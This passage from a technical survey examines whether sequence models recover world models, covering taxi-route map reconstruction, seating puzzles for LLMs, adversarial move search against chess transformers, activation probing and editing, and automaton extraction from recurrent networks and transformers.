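4. If the real city has no such street, add a false one to an intersection within a set distance, choosing the intersection from which the route can continue for the most steps.

The algorithm also fails on a route that doesn't end at its destination. A model without errors would produce only real streets, but some sets of routes don't fit any map. For example, if two routes each go one step east from the same corner but have different stated destinations, the map would need two eastbound streets at that corner.

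The random-walk model's map contains streets labeled "northwest" that run east, and others that would need flyovers. Vafa and colleagues tested whether occasional slips could produce such a map by relabeling one direction in 20 percent of a set of valid routes, matching the model's share of invalid routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's was, so they conclude that occasional slips in using a correct map do not explain the model's errors.

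This control matches the share of invalid routes but not necessarily the number of errors in each. A corrupted route contains one error, but the transformer's invalid routes contain several if one wrong turn tends to lead to others. This could explain some of the difference between the maps.

The algorithm also magnifies errors. With at most four exits per intersection and false streets of up to half a mile, it failed on 1,987 of the random-walk model's routes, although only about 1,280 were invalid. About 700 valid routes must have failed because false streets had used up the exits they needed. But the control's map was built with the same algorithm, so this can't explain why it was so much cleaner than the model's. Raising the limits to eight exits and one mile cut the failures to 1,323, but the model's map was still incoherent.

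Random pairs of start and end points are harder than the rides in the training data, and the share of valid routes dropped from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the model. When Vafa and colleagues instead chose pairs as in training and used 50,000 routes, the maps still contained impossible streets.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these faults affect a driver who has to leave the planned route. The model gives directions for a test ride, but at each step there is a fixed probability that another legal direction replaces its choice. A random detour uses any legal direction, and an adversarial detour uses the one that the model ranks lowest. The destination always remains within reach in under 100 steps. Vafa and colleagues report these shares of valid rides:

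| Model | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
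| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model seems unable to recover from even one detour. Its training routes average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1 percent chance of a detour, then 0.99^38, or 68 percent, of 38-turn rides have no detours. The model completed 69 and 66 percent of rides, about as many as if every ride with a detour had failed.

Vafa and colleagues take the table as support for their scores, since the model with the best scores handles detours best. But the table has only three models, and a ride with many random detours looks much like the random walks on which the third model trained. That model's compression score of 0.50 is also a poor predictor of how well it handles detours, since 97 percent of its rides are valid even when random directions replace half of its choices.

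### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same scores to eight large language models, all from 2024 or earlier, using puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. The symbols of this world are statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seatings that fit all statements so far, and a further statement is valid if it fits at least one of them. Six seatings are possible at the start. The statement "Person A is sitting in seat 2" leaves two of them. The statement "Person B is two seats away from Person C" leaves the same two, because B and C must then have the outer seats. Both statements therefore lead to the same state and allow the same further statements.

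For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues gave a model two such histories and asked about five further statements after each. The model failed if it judged any statement valid after one history and invalid after the other. For distinction recall, they asked about five statements from the world's boundary between two states. They didn't measure precision because it would have taken too many queries. The models could reason step by step before answering. Task accuracy is the share of puzzles solved when the statements leave only one possible seating.

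| Model | Task accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(The text of the paper puts the highest compression score below 40 percent, and its appendix puts it at 0.35, but the table has 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.)

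GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. A tiny error rate can produce a low score on the taxi test because it checks 30 long continuations, but the puzzle test checks only five statements, so a score this low takes a higher error rate. If GPT-4 misjudges each statement independently with probability e, it gives the same verdict on all five after both histories with probability (1 − 2e(1 − e))^5. This equals 0.21 when e is about 0.16, or roughly one wrong judgment in six. So a model can work out the seating when only one is possible, but often be wrong about which statements could still be true when several seatings are possible.

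### Training a model to predict its own next state

Better training can improve the taxi scores. Teoh and colleagues found that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the random walks, the amount of training Vafa and colleagues had used. They trained a transformer for six passes, with 88 million parameters and 48 layers, four times as many layers as Vafa and colleagues' small model. With ordinary next-token training, it reached a compression score of 0.65.

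That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.50, because Teoh and colleagues tested pairs at most 50 steps apart, instead of up to 100. They argue that random walks don't teach a model to plan efficient routes, so it could fail on a long ride even if its map were right. Shorter rides avoid this problem but also make the test easier.

Their own method, next-latent prediction, is the training objective described earlier, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state. The internal state after t tokens, h_t, consists of the final-layer activations. Training penalizes errors in predicting the next token, the distance between the predicted and actual activations, and any difference between the token probabilities that the two imply. For the taxi data, the small network predicted eight steps ahead by running repeatedly on its own output. Developers can discard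 this network after training.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and the small network are both perfect, h_t contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. The probabilities of the next token follow from h_t. For any token that might come next, the small network computes h_{t+1}, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. The probability of every continuation therefore depends only on h_t, so h_t is a self-updating summary in Heng's sense. But h_t may also contain information that doesn't matter, because activations that stored the whole history would satisfy both conditions. Whether two routes to the same intersection end in similar activations has to be measured.

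Teoh and colleagues compared their method with plain training and with two others that also predict several future tokens. In multi-token prediction, separate parts of the network predict the later tokens, while joint prediction takes the tokens in between into account. The effective rank in the table estimates how many dimensions the activations use. The last column gives the share of rides that are valid when random detours replace 75 percent of the model's choices.

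| Training | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction has the best compression score, and the false streets on its reconstructed map are sparse and mostly local. But its score is only 0.06 better than that of plain training, and the table has no error margins. The other rows also weaken the evidence for a link between compression and handling detours. Multi-token training scores ten points higher than plain training on detours, though their compression scores are almost the same. Joint prediction has half the compression score of plain training and still does slightly better on detours.

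Teoh and colleagues also tested a world with 60 states. Each token is one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, a certain kind of rearrangement, and the task is to track the combined effect of all tokens so far. Two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 12 tokens failed on longer ones, with or without the new objective. But the small network from next-latent prediction was over 95 percent accurate at 36 tokens when it started from the transformer's activations for the first token and updated them on its own. Like an automaton, it goes from one state to the next without access to earlier tokens.

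### Language models that plan

The link between training data and recovery also appears in planning. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the language model gemma2-9b-instruct on plans from two standard test worlds. In Blocksworld, an arm stacks and unstacks blocks on a table to form a given arrangement. In Logistics, an airplane moves packages between cities. The state is a list of true facts, such as "block 1 is on block 2", and each action requires certain facts to be true, so either world can be written as a DFA.

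Emami and colleagues trained models on plans from three sources: optimal plans from a standard planning program, random walks made of valid actions, and random walks that never returned to a visited state. Each source supplied the same number of plans. The models trained on each source reached 97 to 100 percent of the goals in new problems of familiar size.

To test recovery, Emami and colleagues stopped a generated plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or not. A version passed if it gave every valid action a higher average log probability per token than every invalid one. This test avoids choosing a threshold, but it covers only the next action. They leave compression and distinction to later work.

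They also tested the Blocksworld versions on problems with 6 to 10 blocks, after training with 3 to 5. The table gives averages over three training runs, in percent:

| Training plans | Ranking passed, Blocksworld | Ranking passed, Logistics | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Valid plans, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks | Valid plans, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 58 |
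| Random walks without repeats | 36 | 33 | 53 | 53 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal plans | 9 | 4 | 59 | 64 | 6 | 10 |

As with the taxis, a model trained only on efficient behavior learns to give other valid actions little probability. Training on walks that never repeat a state has a similar effect, because these walks exclude valid actions that lead back to an earlier state. Emami and colleagues also trained models on plans that stated the full state after each action, but this did not consistently improve the ranking scores.

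Probes on the activations separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly from the middle layers upwards, even in the versions trained on optimal plans, whose probabilities did not separate them. Probes for individual facts predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty, but were poor at predicting which block was on which. Emami and colleagues therefore describe the recovery as partial. They didn't edit the activations to see whether the plans would change, so the versions may not use the information the probes find.

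On the larger problems, the version trained on plain random walks reached no goals, although it had been by far the best at ranking actions. Most of its plans were still valid, meaning they broke no rules. Its training plans had at most five actions, and if its new plans were similarly short, they had fewer chances to break a rule. The version trained on optimal plans reached an average of 59 percent of the goals with six blocks, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 27 points.

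## Searching for sequences that break a chess model

The boundary test samples histories at random, so it can miss a fault that only a few unusual histories reveal. A tester can search for those histories instead. Chess suits this search because a simple program can list the legal moves in any position.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on the move lists of 200,000 games, with each move written as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it goes to. To test state tracking, they gave the model the moves of a game so far and then a starting square. If that square is f1, the next token is the model's prediction for where the piece on f1 goes. The top prediction was a legal square in 97.7 percent of cases for the piece that the player really moved next, and in 91.9 percent for other pieces that could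 move. These are averages over positions from ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity later used the same notation but tested their models against an opponent that looks for mistakes.

### Soundness without a threshold

Let W(s) be the set of valid moves after a history s, and let m(s) be the move that the model plays, which here is always its most probable one. Soundness then means that

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid history s after which some move is possible.

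This definition needs no acceptance threshold because it concerns only the move the model plays. It also applies to any world with a rule that lists the valid moves, even if that world isn't a finite automaton, so the test would work for a corridor with no far end.

A violation of soundness also shows that the model hasn't recovered its world at Vafa and colleagues' threshold of 0.01. Balogh and Jelasity's models have a vocabulary of 71 tokens, so the most probable token has a probability of at least 1/71, or about 0.014. A model that plays an illegal move therefore gives it a probability above the threshold, which means the model accepts it.

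A sound model need not have recovered the state of its world. Suppose the corridor had a third move, S for "stay", that was valid in every room. A model that always played S would be sound without keeping track of the walker. Chess has no move that is legal in every position, so a chess model can't be sound by always playing the same move.

### Five ways to choose White's moves

The adversary is a program that plays White against the model. At each turn it gives every legal move a score and plays the one with the highest score. It succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or produces the end-of-game token before the game is over. Since the adversary itself plays only legal moves, the history is valid up to the model's mistake. Balogh and Jelasity compare five versions:

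- The illegal move oracle tries each legal move and looks up the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply. It plays the move that makes this probability highest.
- The board state oracle uses a probe that reads the board from the model's activations. It plays the move after which the probe's reading is most wrong.
- The adversarial detour is the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in the taxi experiment.
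- The random player picks any legal move.
- The last version plays the legal move that the model considers most likely. The model then effectively plays against itself, with White's illegal moves corrected.

Apart from the random player, these opponents always play the same game from the same opening. Balogh and Jelasity therefore started the games from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from each model's training games. The success rate is the share of openings from which the adversary wins.

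### Nearly perfect on average, broken in nearly every game

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game has more than 150 moves, counting White's and Black's separately.

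One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The distribution objective trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal squares, so that it can tell a bad move from an illegal one. The other two add a joint probe to each of these, which also trains the network to make the board readable from its last layer.

On unseen games, the models trained on the three largest datasets played legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. The adversaries had these success rates against models trained on random games with next-token prediction:

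| Adversary | 500,000 games | 2 million games | 10 million games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move oracle | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| Board state oracle | 0.886 | 0.779 | 0.541 |
| Adversarial detour | 0.946 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Random player | 0.954 | 0.854 | 0.673 |
| Model's own choice | 0.419 | 0.408 | 0.172 |

More training data helps the model against the weaker opponents but hardly at all against the illegal move oracle. When the model trained on 10 million games is tested on unseen games, 99.86 percent of its moves are legal. Its games against the oracle last an average of 51.5 moves after the opening, and the model makes about 26 of those moves. If it were equally likely to make an error on every move, about 4 percent of such games would contain one, but the oracle wins 97 percent of the games.

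In 50 percent of the games, the win came from a false ending, in which the model declared the game over too early, and in 45 percent it came from an illegal move by the model. A false ending is an error for this model because the random games in its training data end only when the rules require it. By contrast, about 70 percent of the Lichess games end early, mostly because a player resigns, the players agree to a draw or someone runs out of time. In the language of that dataset, the end token is therefore a valid continuation in many positions where the rules of chess would let the game go on. When White played the Lichess model's own choices, 21 percent of games had a false ending and only 3 percent ended with an illegal move.

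The results don't depend on the model always playing its most probable move. When the model trained on 10 million random games sampled each token from its four most probable ones, the oracle still won 96 percent of games against it. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the newer LLaMA architecture, and these were even less sound.

### What a broken game proves

A single game that breaks a model proves that the model is unsound, and anyone can check the proof by replaying the moves. It doesn't show how often an ordinary user would meet the error. The share of legal moves on test games measures that, as long as the user's games resemble the test games. The search tests whether an opponent who looks for errors can reach them. These models do very well on the test games and very badly against the search, and the two results are compatible.

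A search that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds an error. The illegal move oracle looks only one reply ahead, so it depends on illegal replies becoming gradually more likely. If a model's error appeared only after one exact sequence, like the corridor's secret walk, illegal replies would not become gradually more likely beforehand, and the oracle could find the error only by luck.

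The results for the Lichess model show that a low success rate can mean the search is weak. The oracle beat the model in about 38 percent of games. When Balogh and Jelasity let the model play both sides without correction, it broke the rules in 43 percent of games. A modified oracle that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of taking the largest, won 48 percent.

### Why the model trained on human games looked sound

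The Lichess model resisted the weaker attacks even better. The random player beat it in 11 percent of games, but beat the model trained on 10 million random games in 67 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model did better because it predicted good moves as well as legal ones. Good moves lead back to the kinds of positions that occur in human games, which the model has seen many times.

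They tested this by starting the games with random legal moves:

| Adversary | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move oracle | about 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Board state oracle | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial detour | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Random player | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Model's own choice | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

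Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model has not captured the abstract rules by which one position leads to the next. But a model can make an illegal move either because it has lost track of the board or because it represents the board correctly and misapplies the rules. The errors rarely show which cause is responsible. Moving a piece from an empty square clearly points to a wrong board, but the most common errors include moving a blocked piece or jumping over another piece, which could have either cause.

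In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave a transformer the board itself, so it did not have to track the position. They left certain kinds of positions out of the training data, such as boards with three white queens, and then tested the model on them and on shuffled starting positions. Between 96 and 99.6 percent of its moves were legal, and 90 percent were legal on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. This suggests that a transformer can apply the rules well in unfamiliar positions, and that much of the Lichess model's difficulty comes from tracking the board. The comparison is loose, though, because the model of Mészáros and colleagues has three times as many parameters and was not tested against an adversary. It also still makes errors. In games from shuffled starting positions, 99.36 percent of its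 moves were legal, and at that rate about 23 percent of games in which it made 40 moves would contain an illegal one.

Random openings may also change which players the model imitates. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on Lichess games and found that a probe could read the players' skill from their activations. After 20 random moves, the probe classified 99.4 percent of games as played by weak players. The larger model's win rate against a weak version of Stockfish was 70 percent from the normal starting position but 17 percent after random moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the win rate after random moves to 43 percent. Imitating weak players can explain bad moves but not illegal ones, since weak players' games in the training data are legal too. A good predictor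 of human games also should not give identical probabilities after two histories that lead to the same position, because the histories can give different evidence about the players.

### Games longer than any in training

The Lichess model trained with the distribution objective, which should help a model learn the rules, played 99.98 percent legal moves on unseen games. The random player still beat it in 91 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the version trained to predict the next token.

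Most of this difference probably comes from the length of the games. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's models, especially those trained on large datasets with the distribution objective, suddenly become unreliable after about 150 moves, the maximum length of their training games. A model that gives all legal moves the same probability doesn't play to win, so its games run long. Against the random player, they averaged 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the next-token version. Illegal moves and false endings, by Balogh and Jelasity's count, account for only 17 of the 91 percent. The rest may be output that isn't a move at all, produced after the game has passed the maximum training length.

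GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and the vectors beyond the longest training game are never trained, so part of the failure on long games could come from the architecture. LLaMA models encode positions differently, and some of them continued to play legal moves beyond 150, although they also became less reliable there. Either way, these models are unsound, because the definition covers valid histories of any length. But the success rate counts a collapse at move 151 the same as an illegal move at move 40, even though they are different faults. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, illegal moves and false endings make up nearly all of the oracle's wins, so length can't explain that result.

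*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) separates the effects of game length and unfamiliar play. The networks were trained on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, so a preference for good moves does not affect the results. A position counts as correct only if the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights and two move counters are all right. The largest networks got 99.95 to 99.99 percent of positions right in human games and 96.6 to 99.0 percent in random games cut to the length of human games. In full-length random games, the best network got only about 80 percent right, and another got 61.2 percent, down from 98.7 percent in the shortened games.

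Long games thus reduced these networks' performance far more than unfamiliar moves did. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the pieces, because long games require move numbers that human games rarely reach. Walker and Lyons list adversarial sequences among the tests still to be done, so their results are also averages.

### Reading the board from the activations

If a model uses an internal board to choose its moves, an attack that corrupts this board should produce illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's board state oracle made the probe's readings worse, but it was less effective than the random player at causing illegal moves in two models trained with next-token prediction, one on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games from Lichess. When the attack did succeed, only 14 percent of the illegal moves by the random-games model and 19 percent of those by the Lichess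 model would have been legal on the board that the probe reported.

The joint probe didn't help much either. It made the board readable with almost perfect accuracy, but the oracle's success rate against the model trained on 10 million random games was 0.976 with the probe and 0.972 without it. It helped the Lichess model a little after 60 random moves, where the oracle's success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.80.

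Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the error of the board probe and one for the error of the next-token prediction. Each gradient gives the direction in which a change to the activations would raise that error fastest. The cosine distance between two directions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000 for each of the 24 models. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board probe and the next-token prediction use independent parts of the activations.

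The gradients are weaker evidence than they look. The activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles anyway. An average near 1 could also come from a mix of cases where the gradients point the same way and cases where they point in opposite directions.

The choice of layer is a more serious problem. By the last layer, a network has mostly determined its prediction, so a board that is still readable there may no longer affect it. Karvonen probed every layer and found the board most clearly in the middle and later ones. In his 16-layer model, the best probe identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a network with random weights.

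Karvonen then edited the model's internal board. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the model used its internal board to choose moves, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on that board from 40.5 to 92.0 percent. Without the edit, illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece.

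The edited model's moves were legal on the original board only 85.4 percent of the time, so at least 6.6 percent of its moves were legal only if the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved to its square. This is good evidence that the model uses the stored board. An edit that merely discouraged the model from moving the removed piece could also have raised the share of moves legal on the edited board, but it would not explain these moves.

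Karvonen's results for single layers of his 8-layer model explain why Balogh and Jelasity may have missed this. After an edit at the fifth layer, 85.5 percent of the model's moves were legal on the changed board. After an edit at the last layer, which Balogh and Jelasity probed, 42.5 percent were legal, barely more than the 41.0 percent without any edit. Their finding that the board has little influence on the next move therefore holds for the last layer but can't be extended to the whole network. Repeating their attack with a probe in the middle layers would be a fairer test.

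Even with the best settings, about 8 percent of the moves from Karvonen's edited model were illegal on the changed board, compared with 0.1 percent for the unedited model on the real one. In one of his examples, deleting one pawn also made the other pawns harder to read.

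## Extracting an automaton from a neural network

The tests so far start from a known world, such as a street map or the rules of chess, and look for sequences on which a model departs from it. A tester can also learn an automaton that describes the network's behavior and compare it with the world's automaton. Learning the automaton is harder than comparing it. To compare the two, a program runs them side by side from their start states, follows every symbol, and lists the pairs of states it reaches. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, the path to that pair is a sequence on which the automata differ. If the list stops growing without such a pair, the automata accept the same sequences, of any length. The five-room corridor and the locked corridor have 6 and 26 states, so the program has at most 156 pairs to check.

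### Grouping the memories of a recurrent network

Like an automaton, a recurrent network updates its memory by a fixed rule each time it reads a symbol. But its memory is a list of numbers, which can take so many values that the network may have a different memory after every history. In 1989, Cleeremans and colleagues found that the memories of a simple recurrent network trained on a regular language form clusters that resemble the states of a DFA. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trace how researchers turned this observation into a method for extracting automata in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*.

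In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the network's memory into equal intervals, which cut the space of possible memories into cells. They treated each cell as one state. Their program starts from the network's initial memory, tries each symbol separately, and records which cell the network lands in. For each new cell, it repeats this step from the first memory it found there. Other researchers replaced the grid with k-means clustering, which sorts a sample of memories into a chosen number of groups.

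A grid soon becomes too large. Splitting each of 50 numbers into two intervals gives 2^50 cells, or about a quadrillion. Clustering avoids this, but both methods fix the groups before extraction starts. If a group contains memories that behave differently, the automaton is wrong, and neither method can detect or repair the error.

### The network as teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran L* with the network as the teacher. A membership query takes one run of the network. For the equivalence query, they use a partition of the memory space as a second guess about the network. The partition defines an automaton in the same way as Omlin and Giles's grid. If L*'s hypothesis and the partition's automaton both describe the network, they must agree with each other, so the teacher explores them together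 and consults the network whenever they conflict:

1. Pair the cell of the network's initial memory with the start state of the hypothesis.
2. Try each symbol in both. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on the resulting history, that history is a counterexample.
3. If a cell already paired with one state of the hypothesis turns up with a different state, one of the two guesses is wrong. Take a distinguishing suffix for the two states (one exists because the hypothesis is minimal), add it to both histories, and run the network on the results.
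4. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either sequence, return that sequence as a counterexample. If not, the network itself separates the two histories, so the cell is too coarse. Split it and start again.
5. If no new cells and no conflicts remain, accept the hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues split a cell by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Each split adds only one cell.

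Suppose the walker starts in room 1 of the three-room corridor, and the network's memory is a single number that equals 0.1 in room 1, 0.5 in room 2, 0.9 in room 3 and −1 after an invalid move. L* has proposed the automaton from the earlier run, where state A is room 1 and state B covers both other rooms. The partition has two cells, one for negative numbers and one for positive numbers. On the empty history, the memory is in the positive cell and the hypothesis is in A. After R, the memory is 0.5, still in the positive cell, but the hypothesis is in B. The suffix L separates A from B. The network rejects L and accepts RL, just as the hypothesis does, so the partition has wrongly put two histories that the network treats differently in the same cell. The teacher therefore splits the positive cell at 0.3.

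On the second attempt, the cell below 0.3 corresponds to A and the cell above it to B. RR leads to 0.9, which is in the upper cell, and to B, so there is no conflict. The teacher has already visited the upper cell, so it doesn't explore further from there and never tries RRR. It accepts an automaton in which the walker can go right forever.

Another cut at 0.7 would have prevented this, because the memory 0.9 would then be in a new cell. A third R from there would lead to −1, which is in the cell already paired with the reject state, while the hypothesis would still be in B. RRR is a counterexample because the network rejects it and the hypothesis accepts it.

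Weiss and colleagues warn that agreement between the two guesses doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network. To avoid accepting an automaton too early, they make the initial split along ten dimensions of the memory space at once, giving up to 1,024 cells, and have the teacher check a few extra sequences. Without these safeguards, the automata extracted from GRUs, a type of recurrent network, averaged only about two states, although the languages needed five or ten. These automata agreed with the networks on 54 to 75 percent of test words.

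A poor partition can cause the extracted automaton to miss states, but it can't add false ones. The teacher confirms every counterexample on the network, and L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so each state in the result reflects a real difference in how the network answers.

### Errors behind perfect scores

This method did better than a fixed partition on networks trained on small random languages. The table gives averages for ten LSTM networks, another recurrent type, with 100 hidden units, trained on languages with ten states and three symbols. Accuracy is how often the extracted automaton agreed with the network on random words of 1,000 symbols.

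| Method | Seconds | States | Words it could classify | Accuracy on those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* with a refined partition | 21 | 23 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Grid with two intervals | 501 (time limit) | 83,402 | 2% | 1.00 |
| k-means clustering | 63 | 12 | 100% | 0.74 |

The method can also find mistakes. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize strings of letters and balanced parentheses. This language is like an endless corridor in which an opening parenthesis is a step right, a closing one is a step left, and the walker must finish in room 1. Because the corridor has no end, no DFA can recognize the language exactly. As L* received counterexamples, it proposed automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting.

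For the GRU network, this pattern did not hold for the next-to-last counterexample, a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. The network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

An LSTM network trained to recognize simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. In 400 seconds, a program that tested random strings found no error beyond the example it started with.

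### Sampling instead of looking inside

The partition requires access to the network's memory. Mayr and Yovine (2018) instead answer equivalence queries by testing random sequences, so their method works for any network that accepts or rejects sequences, with the probably-approximately-correct guarantee described earlier. Weiss and colleagues found that random sampling was enough for the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, but took about ten seconds per language instead of less than one.

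The random sampler did badly on parentheses. Four random symbols from the 28-symbol alphabet spell (()) with a probability of 1 in 614,656. Longer strings with letters between the parentheses offer more chances, but in 400 seconds the sampler reached a nesting depth of only two for the GRU network and three for the LSTM. The refined partition reached a depth of eight for both.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars that can handle unlimited nesting. In a visibly pushdown language, each symbol always opens a bracket, closes one or does neither. A well-formed string, one whose brackets match, can be written as a tree in which each opening bracket has two branches, one for what it encloses and one that begins with the matching closing bracket. A version of L* then learns an automaton that reads trees. An earlier method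 by Barbot and colleagues searched a recurrent network's memory for counterexamples. da Silva and Yovine sample random trees instead, which makes the method usable for transformers.

In both methods, the learner answers "no" for every ill-formed string without querying the network. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, da Silva and Yovine obtained the correct two-rule grammar. They then tested the network on the 78 ill-formed strings that came up during the run, and it accepted 33. When they let the learner use the network's real answers instead, it made 12,001 queries about ill-formed strings, and the network accepted 9,535 of them. The learner chose its queries adaptively, so these figures don't estimate the network's error rate.

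The correct grammar is weak evidence that the network has learned the language. With one kind of bracket and no other symbols, every well-formed string is in the language, so a network that accepted everything would have produced the same two rules. The corridor model that always accepts both moves has the same fault, and a learner that queries only well-formed strings can't detect it.

### Automata with probabilities

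A language model assigns probabilities to sequences instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to extract a probabilistic automaton, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. The learner observes the conditional probability of what comes next given everything before it, because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks as the sequence grows, until all long histories look alike.

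A trained network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after two different histories, so the learner treats values within a set tolerance as equal. As with "don't care" answers, "could be the same state" is then no longer an equivalence relation, which makes the grouping of histories into states ambiguous. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, 0.30 matches 0.38 and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 doesn't match 0.46. Ayache and colleagues use spectral learning to extract such automata instead.

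### Reaching the state without the steps

A transformer has no memory that it updates symbol by symbol, so it is less clear what to partition. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with an automaton that has continuous states, then applies L*. It calls the resulting transitions a "simulation" rather than a true depiction of how the transformer works. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the intermediate system is a separately trained recurrent network, so the extracted DFA describes that network and not the transformer. It argues that a transformer that recognizes a regular language must itself simulate a state, and that it can do so by computing the resulting state from the start state and the whole history.

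A network can compute that function without going through the states in between. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) credits Liu and colleagues (2023) with the result that a few layers are enough for any finite automaton. Such shortcuts are possible because strings of moves can be combined in any grouping. A table can list where a string of moves takes a walker from each room. In the five-room corridor, RR leads from room 1 to room 3, from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5, and hits the wall from the other two. The tables of two neighboring strings determine the table of the joined string. A network can therefore combine 64 moves into 32 pairs, the pairs into 16 groups of four, and so on, finishing in six rounds instead of 64 steps. Twenty rounds are enough for about a million moves. The tables correspond to Myhill's classes, so the corridor has only 56 of them. A network that works this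 way computes where moves 33 to 64 lead from every room without first computing where the walker is after move 32.

Some worlds need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. For example, if the state is whether a string has an even number of 1s, attention can average over all tokens to get the share of 1s, and multiplying by the length gives their number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts worlds into four levels. It proves that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers, averaging attention, and enough numerical precision to count positions can track every world on the first three levels and, if an unproven conjecture in complexity theory holds, none on the fourth. Liu and colleagues had already proved a similar result that allows a different network for each sequence length.

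Training doesn't always find these solutions. The same benchmark paper trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easier levels at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences, some immediately and others at about ten times the training length. They didn't fully learn the hardest level even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet models, which update a memory at every token, solved the first three levels perfectly at all lengths. They also learned the hardest level but didn't generalize fully to longer sequences.

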